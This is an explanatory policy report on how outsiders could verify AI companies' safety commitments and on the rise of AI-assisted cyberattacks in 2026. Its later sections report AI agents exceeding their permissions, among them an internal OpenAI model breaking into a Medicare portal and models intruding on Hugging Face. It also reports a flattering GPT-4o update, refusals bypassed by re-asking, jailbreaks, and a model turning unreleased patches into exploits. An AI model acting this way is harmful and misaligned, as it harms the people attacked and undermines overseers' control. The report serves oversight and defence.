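On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Nobody can enforce that promise, because he made it in a public statement and not in an agreement with a government.

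The evaluators' independence is in dispute too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found many open questions about the field's independence and the state of its science. Shared convictions can affect what people choose to measure, even though they don't make the measurements wrong. For example, a group that worries mainly about AI systems escaping human control may spend little time on stolen passwords. The letter's second condition is the best remedy, because evaluators with other priorities would test other things.

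*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the American digital rights group CDT, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A company that chose a friendly evaluator and a narrow question could advertise the result for years. National institutes are less exposed to this danger because taxpayers fund them. But they depend on the companies they test for access to closed models, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

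### Is the tested model the one in use?

A good test is of little use to customers if the developer has since changed the model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) explains that a hosted model's name directs a request to a service, not to a fixed version of the model. The company can serve different versions to different users under one name. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually flattering. OpenAI reversed it within four days, but the name never changed, so researchers who had tested the model shortly before couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

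A company's own label is the weakest evidence that two versions are the same. OpenAI attaches a "fingerprint" to answers that is meant to show when the configuration changes. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of six model names over two months and found that none of the names, including those with a fixed date, was stable enough to rely on.

An outsider can instead check the answers against the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method for catching a company that advertises one model but answers some requests with a cheaper one. The auditor runs the advertised model on separate computers and calculates how likely it was to produce each answer the company returned. If too many answers are very unlikely, the company is probably using something else. The auditor needs only the text of the answers from the company, but must also have the advertised model's weights,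 so in practice the method suits open-weight models that other companies host.

Occasional substitution is hard to catch. If a company answered 5% of requests with a different model, an auditor who sent 50 requests would have a 92% chance of receiving at least one answer from the substitute (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), but would still have to recognise it among 50 normal-looking texts. Honest companies also run the same model in slightly different ways, and the auditor must not mistake these differences for fraud.

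For closed models, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes that a trusted auditor hold secret material for checking the user-visible summaries of a model's reasoning. Secrecy matters because a company that knows the auditor's questions could tune a new version to answer them like the old one. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that even an auditor who can ask unlimited questions could then miss the change.

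The strongest methods rely on secure hardware, a protected area of a chip that can sign a statement about which program it ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how this could work for a security test:

1. The developer sends the encrypted model to the secure hardware, and the testers send their encrypted attacks. Neither side sees the other's material.
2. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that links the result to the hash of the model and the hash of the test.
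3. When a user later sends a request, secure hardware checks that the model has the same hash and refuses to run if it doesn't.
4. The user receives the answer with a signed statement that ties it to the tested model and the test result.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a variant that uses fewer resources, in which the company records intermediate steps of its calculations. The customer then picks some of these steps and has secure hardware repeat them. If the company used a different model, the numbers won't match.

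With either method, the user of our email assistant could learn that the model in the mailbox is the one that passed the test in London. The user would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The proof would remain valid even if the assistant's maker gave the same model permission to delete mail. A useful proof would also have to cover permissions and filters, and the company would need a new one after every change.

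None of the agreements between governments requires such a proof. As a simpler first step, the Paris signatories could publish the hash of each open-weight model next to its test results in their planned repository.

### Did the developer repair the flaws?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the largest study of what companies do with outside findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluations by institutes, academics and other testers, and judged 179 of the findings to be significant risks. For 154 of these, or 86%, they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

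Companies may still have addressed some of the 86% of risks. A developer may repair a flaw without announcing it, or include the repair in a larger update without naming the tester. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their work with CAISI and UK AISI show that private reports can lead to quick repairs. But customers can't tell a silent repair from no repair. The Belfer Center found that governments made a policy response to only 40 of 211 findings, and only one response involved binding action.

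Self-reports are again the weakest evidence. A better check is for the original testers to repeat their attack. CAISI's combined attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time, so if OpenAI had changed nothing, ten failures in a row would have had a probability of about 0.1%. Ten failed attempts are enough to show that the company repaired something, but not that it blocked the whole class of attack. To check that, the testers have to write new variants, preferably after inspecting the repaired safeguard. Embedded evaluators could also check that the repair has reached every product that uses the model, and an auditor could compare the list of reported flaws with the list of changes.

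None of the main clauses in the Paris Call commits a developer to respond to a finding or let the tester try again. Adding a column for the developer's response to the shared repository would take almost no effort, and missing responses would be easy to see.

### Secrets and openness

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what outsiders see. An embedded evaluator may come across, sometimes by accident, training methods worth billions to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, restricting what they can take off the premises and making them wait before they join a rival. They would also let the developer remove sensitive passages from a report, but have the evaluator state whether the removals affected the conclusions. Without that statement, a company could hide an embarrassing result by claiming it was a trade secret.

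National security is a stronger reason for secrecy, since a published exploit can help attackers the same day. But governments and companies tend to withhold much more than this justifies. They could keep the text of the attacks confidential and still publish the date of a test, the version tested, the kind of access, the number of attempts and successes, and whether the developer has fixed the flaws. If a serious flaw is still unfixed, they could delay publication for a fixed period, as software researchers do. Readers would still have to trust that the attacks were good, but a second institute could check this in private and publish its conclusion under its own name.

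Secure hardware could remove part of the conflict, because it lets testers examine a model without seeing its weights and lets the developer have the model tested without seeing the questions. This may be the only form of testing that rival states would accept, though each would worry that the other had tampered with the chips.

### What a state can check without the developer's consent

Researchers have studied how states that don't trust each other could verify AI agreements, mostly with possible treaties on dangerous AI development in mind. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the measures in eight proposals for international agreements, including satellite surveillance of data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to find out whether a country is doing forbidden research, such as whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations. *Hardware-Level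 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) stresses that the right method depends on the setting, since a national regulator and a treaty inspection body have different needs.

One of the more practical ideas is to check where chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which trusted servers at known places send a signal to a chip and time the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. The method can reveal that a chip has left the permitted area, but it can't recover the chip. Governments could test it on export controls now and use it later to monitor a wider agreement.

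These methods measure computing power, and they would help to enforce a limit on the training of large models. They can't show whether a model obeys hidden instructions. For the security promises in the current agreements, a state that acts without the developer's consent has other options:

- **Open-weight models.** The state can run every kind of test, including tests without safeguards, but only after release.
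- **Hosted products.** Its testers can buy an account and attack the product as a customer would, where the law and the terms of use allow this. They can't switch off the filters, and the company may close their account.
- **Public statements.** Officials can compare a company's Hiroshima report with its published test results, its product documents and known incidents.
- **People.** The state can protect whistleblowers and receive their reports, as the governments in Paris promised to do. A single engineer may know whether a test took place, though a report from one person needs checking.
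- **Its own purchases.** A ministry can refuse to buy a product unless the seller accepts a test. The seller remains free to decline, but loses the contract.

None of this lets a state see a closed model before its release, the developer's internal test logs or the developer's unannounced fixes. To see these, the state needs the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it, such as the one that lets the European Commission demand access to models on the EU market.

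## How far do the agreements protect users from attackers?

A developer can keep every commitment it made in Seoul and Paris, and let outsiders verify this, without making users any safer. The commitments protect people only if models end up with fewer flaws, developers fix flaws faster, misuse becomes harder or more expensive for attackers, or fewer people become victims. Researchers and officials have collected some data on each of these outcomes, but no published study seems to isolate the effect of any of the agreements.

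Attacks using AI rose sharply in autumn 2026, including in the UK and Japan, which have signed most of the agreements. This doesn't prove that the agreements failed, because AI models were also becoming much better at hacking. But many attackers use open-weight models, which no government or developer can take back once they are released.

### Four kinds of protection

If our email assistant had fewer flaws, fewer hidden instructions would work on it. With faster repairs, a new trick would stop working within days of its discovery. Misuse would be harder if a criminal needed hours instead of minutes to get the model to write a fraudulent email. Fewer victims would mean fewer people losing money, data or a contract.

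| Protection | Best available evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer flaws | Government testers found flaws in products of OpenAI and Anthropic | The number of flaws that remain, and the number in similar products that nobody tested |
| Faster repair | OpenAI fixed two flaws within one business day | Repair times for most other findings |
| Costlier misuse | UK AISI's experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak in newer models | The share of the improvement that is due to government testing |
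| Fewer victims | Japan counts reported data breaches, which are rising | The number of victims there would have been without the agreements |

The number of flaws that testers find is especially hard to interpret, because it can rise when products get worse or when testers get better.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) comes closest to a study of the agreements' effects. It examines whether companies kept their promises to the American government, not whether they prevented any attacks. A company could publish every document it had promised and still sell an assistant that follows attackers' instructions. Excellent security could also exist at a company that signed nothing.

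An agreement's effect would be difficult to isolate. Most leading American developers made similar promises at about the same time, so there are few comparable companies that made none. Models also change every few months. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release but not Claude Mythos 5.1, yet comparing the two would mostly reveal differences between OpenAI and Anthropic.

An institute could get better evidence by choosing at random which products to test. If it had time to test only ten of 20 new products, it could have a separate team attack all 20 six months later. A clearly lower success rate against the tested products would be good evidence that testing helps. Companies might object to random selection, but ten products would go untested anyway.

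### The record on the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check than most because they set a deadline: companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Sixteen companies signed in Seoul and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what each company published:

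| Status in METR's list | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers only AI that runs on devices. Nine months after the deadline, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counted eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, as having failed to keep the promise. Some of them may have published a framework since.

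The promise didn't produce all 12 frameworks, because several companies had published theirs before Seoul. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), developers announced more than half of the known frameworks in 2025, the year of the deadline. This suggests that the deadline led some companies to publish sooner than they otherwise would have.

No one seems to have counted how many signatories submitted to outside testing, since METR lists documents rather than tests. At least five of the 20 (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) have agreed to let CAISI test their models, though not necessarily every model. The total could be higher, because other companies may have used private testers. Zhipu (now Z.ai) isn't counted, because CAISI didn't need its agreement to test an open-weight model.

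A published framework may promise very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria for how companies identify, analyse, reduce and oversee risks, and the scores were low. They found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. They add that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power.

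Even where a framework is clear, outsiders often can't tell whether the company follows it, as *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out. By May 2025 Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to having outsiders review their compliance.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* also cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft. Protecting weights matters more for security, because criminals can do far more with stolen weights than with unwatermarked images.

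### Attacks in autumn 2026

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI agent find and exploit weaknesses largely by itself. Security testers originally developed these programs for red teaming. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers combine such programs with cheap open models, or with access to hosted models bought from illegal resellers.

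*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it how to search or what to attack. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection vulnerability, an old type of flaw that can be fixed.

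Japan has the best data on breaches. Its privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily average rose from about ten in September to 52 in October. The true numbers are probably higher, because the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms.

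But the number of reports can exceed the number of attacks, because one break-in at a cloud provider can expose the data of many customers, each of which may have to file a report. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), for example, describes an attack on a single Japanese service, KARTE, on 13 November that led to data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. The regulator's figures also don't distinguish attacks that used AI from others. *Double Trouble* reports only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of attackers with AI tools.

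The FBI followed on 5 December with a warning about campaigns that had targeted critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026) does not give the number of incidents. The title uses "super intelligence" because the administration requires that term for AI (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

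Under one of the FBI's recommendations, our email assistant, which reads emails from strangers, should not be able to make payments, change records or alter settings without a person's approval. Like least privilege, this restriction would have prevented half of the attack on our mailbox.

The NCSC says that good ordinary practice would prevent "nearly everything" it has seen, and that none of the weaknesses is new. The agency wrote much of the advice, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the Argentine case supports its view. Such attacks also produce a lot of suspicious traffic, so an organisation that watches its network has a good chance of noticing them. The NCSC warns that future tools may produce less of it.

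### Why more attacks don't prove that the agreements failed

The agreements could be protecting users even if successful attacks are increasing. If attackers use AI to make six times as many attempts as before, while better security cuts their success rate by a third, four times as many attacks will succeed. Without the better security, six times as many would. To judge the agreements, researchers would have to compare the actual number of victims with the number there would have been without the agreements, which nobody has estimated.

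AI models' hacking ability has grown very quickly, for reasons that have little to do with any agreement. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a Lyptus Research study that measured hacking tasks by how long a person would need to complete them. The length of the tasks that models can complete rose from 30 seconds in 2019 to about three hours in early 2026. Since 2024 it has doubled every 5.7 months, more than quadrupling each year.

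Defenders use the same abilities. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise. Perhaps victims' reports arrived late, or attacks had been rising all along but more slowly than the discovery of flaws.

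The Paris Call came two months after the rise began, so it could not have prevented the first wave. The guidelines for secure AI development have been available since 2023, but they are for people who build AI systems, so they could hardly have helped the organisation in Argentina, whose flaw was in ordinary software.

The rise would be stronger evidence against the agreements if many victims had followed the cyber agencies' advice and attackers had got in anyway. The NCSC instead describes organisations that had left old weaknesses open. This is still a kind of failure, because too few people follow the good advice that governments have agreed on. Agencies could find out how common the problem is by recording after each incident which recommended measures the victim had in place, and publishing the totals.

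The illegal resellers are a clearer problem for the companies that signed. They sell access to models that developers host themselves, so the developers could cut that access off. A test of only how well a model resists jailbreaks would miss this weakness, which lies in how the company checks its customers and monitors their accounts.

### Open-weight models

A developer can repair a hosted model, suspend a customer or withdraw the model. Once it publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses these options, as UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. A government that later joins an agreement can forbid new releases, but it can't recall weights that have already been published.

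The remaining protection is that open-weight models are not as good at hacking as the best closed ones. Three groups have estimated how far behind they are:

| Source | Open-weight models | Lag in hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models in general | About 5.7 months |
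| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an estimate higher than most of UK AISI's range, but the two used different tests, so this doesn't mean that the gap has grown. In the Lyptus study, the lag is the same as the time it takes for ability to double, so at any given moment open models can complete hacking tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

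Open models are also cheap. In UK AISI's tests, one attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model that got equally far. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, cost $1.19, but it got less far. It sometimes refused a task, and the testers got round this by asking again a few times.

These prices limit what better safeguards on closed models can achieve. If either kind of model can do a job, an attacker only has to pay for the cheaper one. UK AISI's experts now need hours to find a universal jailbreak, which is progress, but an attacker can download GLM-5.2 instead of spending those hours. Once open models are the easier option, stronger safeguards on closed models protect people only from attacks that open models can't yet carry out. Those attacks are the most dangerous, so the safeguards are still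 worth having, but they do little against the ordinary break-ins that the NCSC describes.

Open models also make slow updates more dangerous. Developers of open-source software often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study that code to find the flaw. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Governments that want to measure repair times should therefore count until users have the update, since a developer who writes a fix in one day but delivers it three weeks later gives attackers most of those three weeks to exploit the flaw.

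Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model before they release the weights, for example by leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data. If they instead train the model to refuse harmful requests, anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily. Restoring the missing knowledge probably takes more skill and money, because an attacker has to find suitable material and train the model on it. But much of a model's hacking ability comes from general skill in programming and planning, which a developer can't remove without making the model worse for everyone.

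When open models lag six months behind a restricted model, defenders with early access have six months to find and repair flaws before most attackers have a similar tool. Mozilla used Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos, in this way on Firefox. Risky Business' June 2026 newsletter *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* therefore goes too far in concluding from the progress of open models that the debate over access to Mythos no longer matters. The lag does not help organisations that don't install the repairs, however.

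On 1 December 2026, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had just solved UK AISI's hardest hacking test, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. If Epoch AI's estimate of how long open models take to catch up still holds, anyone will be able to download a model with similar abilities in June or July 2027. UK AISI cautions that open models may not match the most recent jumps at the same speed.

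An agreement can therefore do most about an open-weight model before its release, but the most important developers of these models have promised little. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but was among the companies without a framework. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, signed neither the Seoul commitments, which have 20 signatories, nor the Paris Call.

### Models that stay inside the company

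Developers also use models they haven't released, including some they never will. Most of the agreements on testing focus on a model's release, so a company that keeps a model for its own researchers may never reach the point at which it promised to let outsiders test it.

An internal model can still harm people outside the company. The agent that got into the Australian Medicare portal was an internal OpenAI model without the safeguards of the public versions, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during their development. Neither victim was a customer using the models. Anyone who stole an internal model would also get abilities that no public model has, which makes the companies' poor record on protecting weights more worrying.

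The Seoul commitments apply only loosely to models that never leave the company. The signatories promised to assess risks before deployment in every case, but before and during training only "as appropriate". Their promise "not to develop or deploy" a model whose risks are too high does cover these internal models. However, without outside testers, only the company knows whether a model has crossed a threshold.

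Internal models are in one respect easier to deal with than open-weight ones, because the developer still controls the only authorised copies. It can restrict the model's internet access, monitor it and switch it off. An agreement made next year could therefore still cover a model that exists today. Governments could begin by counting a new model's first use inside the company as a deployment, so that every promise that now applies before release would apply before internal use.

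### The case for the agreements

Defenders of the agreements can point to the weaknesses that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. When OpenAI fixed them, it protected all of the product's users at once, without their having to install anything. Nobody knows how many people this saved from attacks, and OpenAI might have found the flaws itself later. But fixing such flaws before criminals find them is well worth a few weeks of work by government testers.

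Shared methods are the next benefit. Institutes in ten countries can now use tests that they could not have developed alone, and they have learned from joint exercises how easily a small difference in method changes a score. This protects people only indirectly, by giving governments a better chance of noticing when a new model, including an open-weight one, makes a serious kind of attack easier, and of warning the people who run hospitals and power stations.

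Outsiders can also hold companies to published promises. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), civil society groups released a public tracker of the commitments after the Seoul deadline passed. Anyone can use it to check whether a company published a framework. The Paris Call will be harder to track because it sets no deadlines.

Another argument is that voluntary agreements build trust and experience that governments can use to write firmer rules. Yoshua Bengio took this view in 2024, when he welcomed the Seoul commitments but said formal regulation would have to back them up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Critics can reply that companies may use voluntary promises to argue that laws are unnecessary.

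Some evidence so far supports Bengio's side. Stelling and colleagues note that new legislation increasingly builds the companies' frameworks into reporting requirements. A company may then have to explain to an authority how it follows a framework it wrote voluntarily. Lawmakers also save time because they can start from documents companies already use.

Laws that copy the agreements may also copy their weaknesses. If a law requires a company to follow its own framework and the framework is vague, the company can obey the law without changing anything. Legislators could prevent this by setting minimum requirements for the frameworks, such as which attacks a company must test for, how soon it must fix the flaws testers find, and what it must do before it publishes a model's weights.
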